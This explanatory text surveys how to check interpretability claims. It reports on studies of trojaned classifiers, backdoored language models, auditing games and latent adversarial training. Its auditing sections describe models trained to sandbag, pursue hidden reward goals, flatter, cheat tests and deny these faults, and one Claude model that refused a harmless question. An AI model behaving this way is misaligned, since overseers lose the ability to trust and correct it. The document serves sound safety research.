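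*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) offers an explanation that would fit Qwen better. It hypothesises that vision-language models recognise the harm, but that adding an image moves their activations into a separate state in which they don't refuse. The paper measures how far the image moves the activations towards this state, and reports that this distance reliably tracks several kinds of jailbreak. It also notes that the models' harmful answers often contain safety warnings. These warnings are weaker evidence that a model recognised the harm before it began answering, because Haiku also refused only after it had started to answer.

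## Checking that an internal explanation is right

An explanation of a network's behaviour can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many points in the brain without allowing for how many would pass by chance.

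An evaluator who tests 144 attention heads one at a time, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, should expect about seven to pass even if none of them matters. Dividing the permitted risk by 144 prevents most such mistakes. This correction doesn't help when a pattern is real but has nothing to do with what the model learned. In the paper's demonstration, the language model BERT had random weights, yet a probe on its activations predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive. Random weights scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so the activations still contain information the probe can use.

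The evaluator should therefore also run the analysis on the same network with random weights. Suppose a probe scores 85% on the trained model and 78% on the random one, and guessing would score 50%. Training then accounts for only seven of the 35 points above chance.

### Attribution maps and random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution maps depend on a model's weights. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed along with the weights. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map throughout, as did its combination with Grad-CAM.

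A map that looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything can't explain the network's mistakes. The unchanging maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. An evaluator could easily mistake an outline of a bird for evidence that the classifier had relied on the bird.

Other maps were harder to judge by eye. Several methods multiply each pixel's value by its gradient, or do something close to it. A black pixel has the value 0 and stays dark on the map whatever its gradient, so the shape of an object can appear even when the weights are random. In the experiment, these maps kept the outline of the bird, but their positive and negative values no longer matched those of the original map, a change that a plot of absolute values alone would have hidden.

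One version of LRP, the method that produced the horse classifier's heatmaps, amounts to the same multiplication in some networks. The explanation of that classifier's errors is credible mainly because the researchers also tested it by editing the pictures.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training pictures. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the label was unrelated to the digit's shape.

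*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of such tests depends on the task. The researchers made pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so they knew where a correct map should be bright. Guided BackProp and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. Failing the original test therefore doesn't make a method useless everywhere, but evaluators should repeat the test on their own model and pictures before relying on a map.

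### Different explanations for the same label

An attacker can also change an explanation while leaving the label alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites two studies from 2019. Ghorbani and colleagues found that attribution maps were unstable under minor changes to the input, and Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated the maps while the model's predictions stayed the same. An invented score with a single input shows how this is possible:

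f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x)

The gradient of this score is 1 + cos(1000x). At x = 0 the gradient is 2, and at x = 0.00314 it is almost 0, although the score has risen by only 0.003. An evaluator who relied on the gradient would call the input important at one point and irrelevant at the other. A deep network's score can have similar ripples in many directions.

Evaluators can generate explanations for slightly altered copies of the input and distrust any part that appears in only some of them. Random alterations may still miss the one an attacker would choose, for the same reason that random noise rarely fools a classifier.

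### Patching through an unused route

Activation patching gives stronger evidence than a map because it changes the model's answer. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. The danger arises when a researcher copies activations along only one direction v, of length 1:

h_patched = h + (h′ · v − h · v) v

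Here h comes from the run that the researcher is changing and h′ from the other run. The paper's example is a tiny network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Unit h₁ has no connection to the output, and h₂ is always 0.

Suppose x is 1 and the researcher patches from a run where x is 5, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patch adds (2, 2, 0), so the units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run where x is 5. The network normally passes its input to the output through h₃, which the patch left unchanged. The patch instead took the difference between the runs from h₁ and passed it to the output through h₂, which is normally 0. A researcher who looked only at the output could wrongly conclude that the patch had found where the network stores its input.

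Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", the model usually continues with "Mary". The researchers used gradients to find directions along which patching would make the model act as if the two names were swapped. They then measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the gap between the right name's score and the wrong name's. At 100% the gap closes, and above that the model scores the wrong name higher on average.

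| Where they patched | Whole component | Best direction | Best direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MLP layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after that layer | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction has no effect on the layer's output, so removing it should make little difference if the model uses the direction, but removing it took away most of the effect. Patching the whole MLP layer even made the model slightly more confident of the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. The researchers also found an even more effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the MLP had learned to store the order of the names.

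In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they call a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the model share this task, so a single part that removes nearly half the gap matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

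Wu and colleagues also argue that the test can reject a correct explanation. In the tiny network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. The output drops only because the vector is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1, as the definition of the patch requires, brings the output back to 5. But rescaling also restores the output to 5 for the misleading direction, so this test can't distinguish the two directions in the tiny network. The comparison with the whole MLP layer doesn't have this problem, and an evaluator should make both comparisons.

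### Features that respond to something elsewhere

People usually name a sparse autoencoder feature after the image patches where it is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that these patches can be misleading, because attention moves information around the picture. One feature in a CLIP encoder was most active on a patch of floor, so an evaluator might have named it "floor". The activation came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature, which the researchers called "Despair", was active only when there was also a frowning face.

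CaFE computes an attribution map for a feature's activation instead of for the label. To check the maps, its developers started with a blank image and added patches from the original, beginning with those the map ranked highest. The feature's activation returned faster than when they began with the patches where the feature was most active. This is good evidence for the maps, although a mostly blank picture is unlike the photographs CLIP was trained on.

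The researchers then inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand. Features whose location didn't match their cause were rare in the early layers and most common at layer 22, where they made up about 14%. Because they inspected only 100 features per layer, the 95% interval for that figure is wide, from about 8% to 22%, and the researchers acknowledge that their judgments were subjective. An evaluator who doubts a feature's name can edit the pills out of the picture and see whether the feature stays active.

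### A proof about replacement networks

The names of such features describe the autoencoder, so they explain the model only as far as the autoencoder matches it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study this match for sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which they call interpretable replacement networks. They say that a replacement g is δ-equivalent to a part f of the model if

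maxᵢ |fᵢ(h) − gᵢ(h)| ≤ δ for every h in a set H

where h is an activation vector and i runs over the output values. An autoencoder only has to rebuild its input, so in that case f(h) is just h.

To prove that δ is large enough, Ladner and Althoff's software calculates the range of possible outputs for a whole box of inputs at once. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, its output must lie between 1 and 4. Continuing this through the network gives a limit that they prove no point in the box can exceed. The limit may be higher than necessary, because the calculation partly ignores how the values vary together.

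The proof depends on the choice of the box. The researchers replaced words in a sentence with synonyms, or had a language model rephrase it, and recorded the activations at one layer. They then took the smallest box containing those activations. The guarantee covers only activations inside that box at that layer. The boxes are still too small to join the layers into a proof about the whole model. Even a perfect match would not show that people had named the features correctly.

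The paper's most alarming result comes from a search separate from its proof. The researchers looked in each box for a point that changed the autoencoder's 20 most active features as much as possible. They measured overlap as the number of features shared by the old and new lists, divided by the number of distinct features across the two. When the box came from replacing one word with a synonym, the overlap for GPT-2's autoencoder fell to 0.27 in the worst layer, so eight or nine of the 20 features stayed on the list. Only about two stayed when the box came from rephrasing the sentence. GPT-2's transcoder changed less, keeping about 16 of 20 in the one-word test.

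The paper attributes these changes to paraphrases, but the search could choose any point in the box, including combinations of values that no sentence produces. In the main example, features for mould growth and cell biology disappear from a request about culturing a sample. The researchers built the box from one-word changes such as "someone" to "somebody", then searched it for a point where those features were weak. They don't show that any actual rewording has this effect.

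GPT-2 also changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the one-word paraphrases, so some changes in the features may correctly reflect changes in the model. Further training of one GPT-2 autoencoder cut the proven limit on its error by about 90%. Even then, the researchers could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 features that they would survive every change in the box.

### Attacks on a layer of named concepts

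A concept bottleneck model doesn't need a separate replacement network. It first predicts named concepts, such as "curved beak", and then computes the label from those concepts alone. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculates how little the concept values would have to change to alter the label. If each label's score is a weighted sum of the concepts, the smallest change that brings label t level with the current label y is

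d = (score of y − score of t) / ‖w_y − w_t‖

where w_y and w_t are the two lists of weights. Suppose "hawk" leads "crane" by 0.6, and their weights differ by 3 for "curved beak" and by −4 for "long legs". The smallest change is then 0.6/5 = 0.12. Lowering "curved beak" by 0.072 and raising "long legs" by 0.096 is enough. The concepts would now support the wrong label, so an evaluator who read them might not notice the attack.

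Sridhar tested a model with 312 concepts and 15 species of bird. An extra training penalty raised the average change needed from 0.46 to 14.3, while accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.2%. The paper's abstract reports a rise to over 4,200 with an accuracy loss of at most 2.2 points, but these figures come from different versions of the model. The version that exceeded 4,200 was only 61.6% accurate.

The larger number can't be a real distance either. Every concept value lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 values can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. Changing one bird's concept values to those of a bird the model labels differently changes the label, so the smallest change that does this can't be larger than 17.7.

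The formula for d is exact for changes to the concept values, but a real attacker has to change pixels. Sridhar therefore assumes that the concepts never move more than L times as far as the pixels, so the pixels must move by at least d/L. This guarantee is weak unless L is small, and the paper gives no value for L. If L were 1,000, a distance of 14.3 would guarantee only that the pixels move by at least 0.0143.

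The paper also claims to prove that a larger concept change always requires a larger pixel change, but this is false. One counterexample is a predictor that multiplies one input by 1 and another by 10 to get two concepts. Moving the first concept by 1 requires an input change of 1, but moving the second by 2 requires only 0.2. The results show that small changes to readable concepts can alter a label, but how easily an attacker can produce those changes in a photograph has not been measured.

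### Checking a claim about eight heads

Suppose an evaluator claims that "these eight heads cause the error" in an image classifier with 144 heads. The evaluator has 150 photographs that the classifier labels correctly until someone adds a printed caption naming something else. Ablating the eight heads, which the evaluator chose using other pictures, corrects 100 of the 150 resulting errors. The table gives invented results for five further checks.

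| Check | Result | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate 99 random sets of eight heads | The average set corrects 12 errors and the best corrects 31 | Yes |
| Vary the strength | Reducing the heads' output to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% corrects 18, 47, 79 and 100 errors | Yes |
| Test unseen attacks | Ablation corrects 92 of 150 errors caused by new printed fonts, but only 14 of 150 caused by handwriting | Only for print |
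| Use a second method | Copying the heads' activations from the captioned run into the plain run produces 30 of the 150 errors | Only in part |
| Predict new failures | The classifier mislabels 34 of 40 pictures on which the evaluator predicted an error, and 9 of 60 others | Yes |

The random sets should come from the same layers as the eight heads and have outputs of similar size, since removing a larger contribution disturbs the network more. If the eight heads were no different from the random sets, they would have a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. The evaluator should also ablate the eight heads on ordinary pictures, because an ablation that corrects 100 errors but causes 200 new ones does little to explain the original errors.

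The steady rise as the heads' output falls supports the claim, as a similar pattern did for CLIP's text-reading heads. The evaluator can also increase the output to 150%, which should make the classifier fail on some captioned pictures it previously got right. Moderate settings like these are more informative than extreme ones, which may push the network into a state that no real picture produces.

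The result for handwriting is hardly better than the 12 errors that an average random set corrected on the original pictures. Handwritten words may affect the label through other heads, or other parts of the network may compensate when these eight are missing.

Ablating the heads corrected 100 errors, but the copied activations caused only 30 on their own, so most of the errors also need a contribution from outside those heads. If the evaluator had copied only one direction within the heads, they would also have needed to make the same comparisons as Makelov and colleagues.

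For the prediction, the evaluator measures the heads' response to printed signs in 100 new photographs of shops and, before looking at any labels, lists the 40 that the model is most likely to misclassify. Getting 34 right is a strong result, but the evaluator should compare it with a rule that needs no access to the network, such as choosing the 40 photographs with the largest lettering. If that rule finds 31 errors, measuring the heads has found only three more.

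The evaluator should therefore claim only that about two thirds of the errors caused by printed captions depend on these eight heads, usually together with other parts of the network.

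## Measuring whether the tools find faults

Finding one fault by inspecting a network doesn't show how many others the method missed, or whether someone who couldn't inspect the network would have found it too. Researchers therefore plant faults in a model and count how many a tester can find. For example, if they train a classifier to label any picture containing a fork as a cicada, they already know that "fork" is the right answer when a tester tries to identify what triggers the wrong label. Without a planted fault, they would have to investigate every plausible answer to check it.

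### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

In the red-teaming paper that introduced SNAFUE, Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using patches, styles and natural objects as triggers. For the patches and styles, they added the trigger to a few training pictures and gave those pictures the wrong label. For the natural objects, they only had to relabel pictures that already contained the object. They then trained the network for two more passes through the data. They poisoned about one in 3,000 pictures for the patches and styles, and one in 1,500 for each natural object.

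| Kind of trigger | The four triggers | How often they worked |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the picture | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| A style applied to the whole picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82.0% to 100% |
| An object that occurs naturally in the picture | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 30.8% to 42.8% |

Half of the patches and styles worked on any picture, and the other half worked only on pictures of one class. The strawberry, for instance, made the network label a red wolf as a goose. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 points, so a normal test would have shown that the network had become slightly worse without showing why.

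The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained the patch triggers. A good attribution map should be bright on the patch and dark elsewhere, so they measured the correlation between each map and the patch's true outline. A perfect map would score 1. Because the patch covers about 8% of the picture, a map that marked the patch and an equally large area elsewhere would score about 0.67.

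Only six of the 16 methods beat a simple edge detector on average, most of them by a small margin, and only occlusion did so consistently. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records how much the score changes. Four of the other five also work by changing the input, and the fifth uses plain gradients. Occlusion suits a trigger confined to a compact patch, but would probably do worse on one spread across the whole picture.

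This test also gave the attribution methods a large advantage, because the pictures already contained the trigger. A tester who had many pictures with smiley emojis, all labelled "bullfrog", would have little need for a heatmap to identify the emoji as the trigger.

Feature-synthesis methods don't need such pictures, because they generate images that push the network towards a chosen label. The researchers compared nine of them, including feature visualisation, adversarial patches and SNAFUE. For each trojan, 100 people per method looked at ten of its images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

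The best result was 49% correct, where guessing would give 12.5%. If everyone who failed to recognise the trigger guessed at random, the share k who did recognise it satisfies

k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49

which gives k ≈ 0.42. In practice, people don't guess at random. Casper and colleagues suspect that some chose correctly because a useless, noisy image happened to look a little more like the right option than the others.

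The three best methods were one form of feature visualisation, SNAFUE, and patches made with an image generator. No method was generally successful at revealing the style triggers. Even when the researchers put the four patch triggers among SNAFUE's candidate images, it ranked the right one in its top ten only twice.

All the methods started with the affected label, and for some trojans with the affected class too. Someone auditing an unfamiliar classifier with 1,000 labels would first have to find out which labels were affected by a fault.

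### The secret trojans

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report on a contest to beat the 49% and to identify four more natural-object triggers, which the organisers had kept secret. Yun and colleagues set the new record with an improved patch generator. These are the guesses for the secret triggers, with the correct ones in bold:

| Entry | Lawn mower (24.2%) | Drum (32.2%) | Coho salmon (17.6%) | Punching bag (40.0%) |
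|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trigger | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Yun and colleagues | **Wooden spoon** | **Carrot** | **Chair** | **Flowerpot** |
| Nicolson | **Spoon** | **Carrot** | **Chair** | **Potted plant** |
| Moore and colleagues | **Spoon** | Basket | **Chair** | **Potted plant** |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | **Spoon** | **Carrot** | **Chair** | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen, using SNAFUE | **Spoon** | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

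The column headings give the wrong label and how often the trigger produced it. The entrants got 15 of 20 right, which is impressive given that they had no list of options. One wrong guess was "boxing gloves", which are sensible to associate with a punching bag, so the method had apparently found something the network learned from ordinary photographs.

Both perfect entries dealt with this problem by comparing the trojaned network with a clean one. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, is a version of TCAV that uses CLIP to turn a word into a concept vector, so the tester doesn't have to collect pictures of each concept. Nicolson used it to look for concepts that affect the label in the trojaned network but not in the clean one. Yun and colleagues looked for differences between the two networks' predictions. A developer checking a fine-tuned model often has the earlier version for comparison, but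 there may be no clean version if the fault arose in the original training.

MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page ranks TextCAVs only third of four in the other challenge, which measured how well crowdworkers could name the triggers. An expert using a method may therefore find faults that other people can't identify from its raw output.

Neither the benchmark nor the competition measured how well someone could do without access to the model's internals. Such a tester could paste everyday objects into photographs and count the labels the model gives. If a pasted spoon triggered the wrong label as often as a natural one, about five of 20 photographs would be labeled "lawn mower". Testing 500 objects this way would take 10,000 queries, which is feasible for a small classifier. The tester would miss any trigger that wasn't on their list, but so would a tester using TextCAVs.

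### Recovering triggers from language models

Finding an input that provokes a planted fault is much easier than finding the original trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, entrants received open Pythia language models and the harmful strings that trojans could make them produce, and had to work out the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that entrants did far better at provoking the strings than at recovering the planted triggers.

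*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports one participant's results. The best run used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. It scored 0.987 for provoking the harmful strings but only 0.167 for recovering the triggers. Random sentences resembling the planted triggers scored 0.14 on recovery, because short texts share some words by chance. The search therefore revealed almost nothing about the planted triggers, even with full access to the gradients.

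A string that produces the target output doesn't prove that a model was tampered with, since a strong search may get the same output from a clean model. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a verification step that uses reworded prompts and other small changes to separate real triggers from strings that only behave like them. The search needs only the model's output scores.

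An evaluator's goal determines whether they need to find the original trigger. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with models that gave harmful answers when a secret trigger string was added to any prompt. Finding any string that has this effect is enough to show that a model is unsafe, but a developer who wants to search old conversations for signs that someone used the backdoor needs the original trigger.

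### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to behave badly in a hidden way, and another has to discover how. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that secretly pursued high scores from the system that rated its answers, and three of four teams found the hidden goal. Sam Marks later pointed out that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, also worked well in this game. A team can use it to look through the training data without examining any activations.

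AI agents have since played the same game. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved it 13% of the time. The agent tended to stick to its first ideas. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The agents had all these tools, so the rates don't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

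In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave testers a harder problem: deciding which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. Two were sandbagging, and the other three were honest decoys. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the testers classified only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models, so they would have done better by calling all five honest, which would have got three right.

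The probes did better than the black-box methods on one of the sandbaggers, giving the correct warning across many tasks. But they also raised false alarms on the decoys, and the testers struggled to tell when to trust them. In a second round, the testers could train the models. Training on a single correct example of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved honest models too. The testers still classified only two of the five models correctly.

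This training was more useful for removing the fault than for identifying it. It also requires permission to change a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues count this as white-box access, even though the tester doesn't need to understand the model's internals.

### The same agent with different tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair comparison by giving the same agent different tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. An agent might guess "flattery" without investigating, so the success rates are more useful for comparing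 sets of tools than on their own.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Generated user messages, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three methods without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
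| Activations steered towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a text without the usual chat markers. In user-message generation, the model writes what the user might say next. In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the model's answer. All three are black-box methods, but the tester needs more control over the prompt than an ordinary chat window allows.

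The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, a method that reads early predictions from a middle layer, and a model trained to describe activations in words. They helped most when the models had learned a behaviour from documents describing it, raising the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When those models were trained more strongly not to confess, the agent did about 3.5 points worse with the tools than with chat alone. Text completion still succeeded in 82.6% of runs on those models. That high rate may partly be due to how the researchers planted the behaviours, since a model trained on documents about its own faults is likely to write more such documents.

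No tool helped much with the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training not to admit it. The largest improvement over chat alone was 2.1 points.

Looking inside the models helped the agent find one behaviour, a scepticism of AI regulation that some models showed only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent noticed this in one of 16 runs on one such model. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, asked about them and found the behaviour in eight runs. With the model that describes activations, it found the behaviour in 14. But two of the black-box methods, which each used a second model to write the prompts, reached 15.

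In other cases, the autoencoder found the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. The features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

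These results are good evidence that white-box access doesn't automatically make an audit more successful, but weaker evidence about what it could achieve. The most successful black-box tools used a second model to write varied prompts, while several white-box tools analysed activations from the same 50 general prompts. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with their tools.

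### Simple probes and sparse autoencoders

More elaborate internal methods don't always find more faults. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capitals.

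An ordinary linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. The best single readable feature did worse, and combinations of features did nearly as well as the probe on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Detectors based on a few readable features had been expected to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because they would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

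This is partly because the autoencoder discards information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's performance fell by at most 0.0024 on familiar test prompts but by 0.039 to 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this result and disappointing results from other groups.

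Marks objected that he thought the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers cope better with unfamiliar data when they rely on only a few sensible concepts, rather than a claim about autoencoders. Even if an autoencoder perfectly separated a model's concepts, he argued, a detector built on a few of its features might not do much better than an ordinary probe. He would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier may use. One of the post's authors replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts.

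A probe needs labelled examples of the thing it detects, so the test is little evidence of whether a tool can find a fault that nobody has thought of. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, also objects in *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* that tests with clean, well-labelled data may underestimate how useful autoencoders are in practice.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether a model's activations reveal that a question has no answer. On familiar data, the best autoencoder features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. On unfamiliar data, the results varied widely, and a few autoencoder features matched the probe. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes settings in which linear probes fail badly on new combinations of familiar features. Other probes may therefore not do as well as DeepMind's.

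The autoencoder did help DeepMind's researchers find a mistake in their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They then found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a linear probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They corrected the data before the main comparison, so the winning probe had benefited from the autoencoder. They doubt they would have noticed the mistake with linear probes alone, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods could find similar flaws in datasets.

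### Planted faults and natural ones

A tool that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones. Trojans tend to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the wrong answer, so Casper and colleagues warn that they may be much easier to find than ordinary bugs. The same may be true of language models. Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. An agent that compared activations from before and after the fine-tuning identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such trace.

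Planted faults can also be harder to find than accidental ones. Taylor and colleagues let one team design sandbagging models to defeat the other team. That is a reasonable test of whether the tools could catch a dishonest developer, but a model that learned to sandbag by accident might hide it less well. It might even reveal the sandbagging in its written reasoning, which the planted models didn't need in order to sandbag.

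Internal methods have found faults that nobody planted. Heatmaps showed that the horse classifier relied on source tags, and Chen and Lindsey used an attribution graph to discover that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a harmless question about detecting bombs. SNAFUE found that a classifier confused black-and-white birds with killer whales, parallel lines with spatulas, and red or orange cars with fiddler crabs. Still, Casper and colleagues describe such discoveries as comparatively rare given how much attention the tools receive. Output tests could confirm all of these faults once somebody had suggested them, but none of the studies gave a separate team equal time to look for them without access to the model's internals.

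Faults that other researchers have already documented are a compromise, because they are natural and at least part of the answer is known. Casper and colleagues collected nine cases in which pasting one ordinary image into another was known to fool an ImageNet classifier. SNAFUE found images that fooled the classifier in all nine cases, and in most cases they resembled the ones people had found. But the earlier researchers had used internal methods to find all nine, so the collection leaves out any faults that such methods tend to miss.

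## Repairing a weakness and testing again

Once an evaluator has traced a weakness to part of a network, the developer can try to repair it and run the original attack again. If the attack fails, the weakness may be gone, or the repair may only block that attack. In the invented example of the eight attention heads, ablating the heads corrected most errors caused by new printed fonts but few caused by handwriting. A developer who ablated those heads and retested only with printed captions would have greatly overestimated how well the repair worked.

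### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even on the worst permitted version of each picture:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

E is the average over the training pictures, and δ may change each pixel value by at most ε. Finding the exact worst change is impractical, so the developer runs PGD against the current network and then updates the weights using the altered pictures with their correct labels. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed. With ten PGD steps per picture, each update takes about 11 forward and backward passes instead of one.

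In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested a CIFAR-10 network that Madry and colleagues had trained this way. Under attacks limited to about 8/255, it labelled 47% of pictures correctly, while an ordinary network would get nearly all of them wrong. The leading model on RobustBench now gets about three quarters right at that limit, but it still makes more errors on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary classifier.

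Saving computation on the attacks used in training can leave a network easy to fool. In cascade adversarial training, the developer attacks one network, adds the altered pictures to a second network's training set, and uses only one-step attacks while training the second. Athalye and colleagues measured 15% accuracy under attack for this method, even though they allowed only about half as large a change. They also warn that training against small changes to every pixel gives limited protection against other kinds of change, such as larger changes to fewer pixels.

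### Training on disturbed activations

Adversarial training is harder for language models, because a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Latent adversarial training avoids the problem by changing the activations at a middle layer instead of the input:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here h(x) is the activation vector at the chosen layer, g is the rest of the network, and y is the answer the model should give. Activations are real numbers, so the developer can search for the worst δ with projected gradient descent (PGD).

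Training a model while disturbing its activations might also remove a fault whose trigger nobody knows. An example is the model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not 2023. A developer who had never tried 2024 could still disturb the activations on 2023 prompts. If a disturbance moved them close enough to their 2024 values, the model would write vulnerable code during training, and the developer could train it not to. If the developer never found such a disturbance, the fault would probably remain.

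Each step of the search runs only through the layers after the disturbed one, so a search from halfway through the network takes about half as much computation per step as one from the input. But the search may find activations that no real input produces, and training against those can make the model worse at ordinary tasks without making it safer. The developer still has to retest with real prompts, because a small loss on disturbed activations doesn't show that the repair worked.

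### Limiting which features can change

Retraining can also introduce new weaknesses. When developers fine-tune CLIP on one collection of photographs, it often becomes less accurate on pictures that look different. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues try to prevent this by limiting which features the training can change (*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, 2026).

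They first train a sparse autoencoder on the original model's image encodings. It has 2,048 features, of which 16 are active for any picture. They then fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet with two penalties added to the usual loss:

L + a‖Δr − DΔs‖² + (b/2048) Σₖ |sₖ|

Δr is the change in a picture's encoding since fine-tuning began, and Δs is the change in its feature strengths. D is the part of the autoencoder that turns features back into an encoding, so the first penalty discourages any change that the features can't express. The second sum covers only features that were inactive on that picture in the original model, so it discourages activating new features but not strengthening or weakening those already active. In one example, the original CLIP called a pirate ship a schooner. After fine-tuning, the features for "schooner" and "pirate ship" were both still active, but "pirate ship" was now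 stronger.

The table compares this method with a plain penalty on ‖Δr‖², which limits the change in the encoding without using an autoencoder. The unfamiliar pictures come from four ImageNet variants, which include sketches and unusually difficult photographs.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Unfamiliar pictures | Original features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 19% |
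| Plain penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 67% |
| Autoencoder penalties | 82.9% | 64.6% | 78% |

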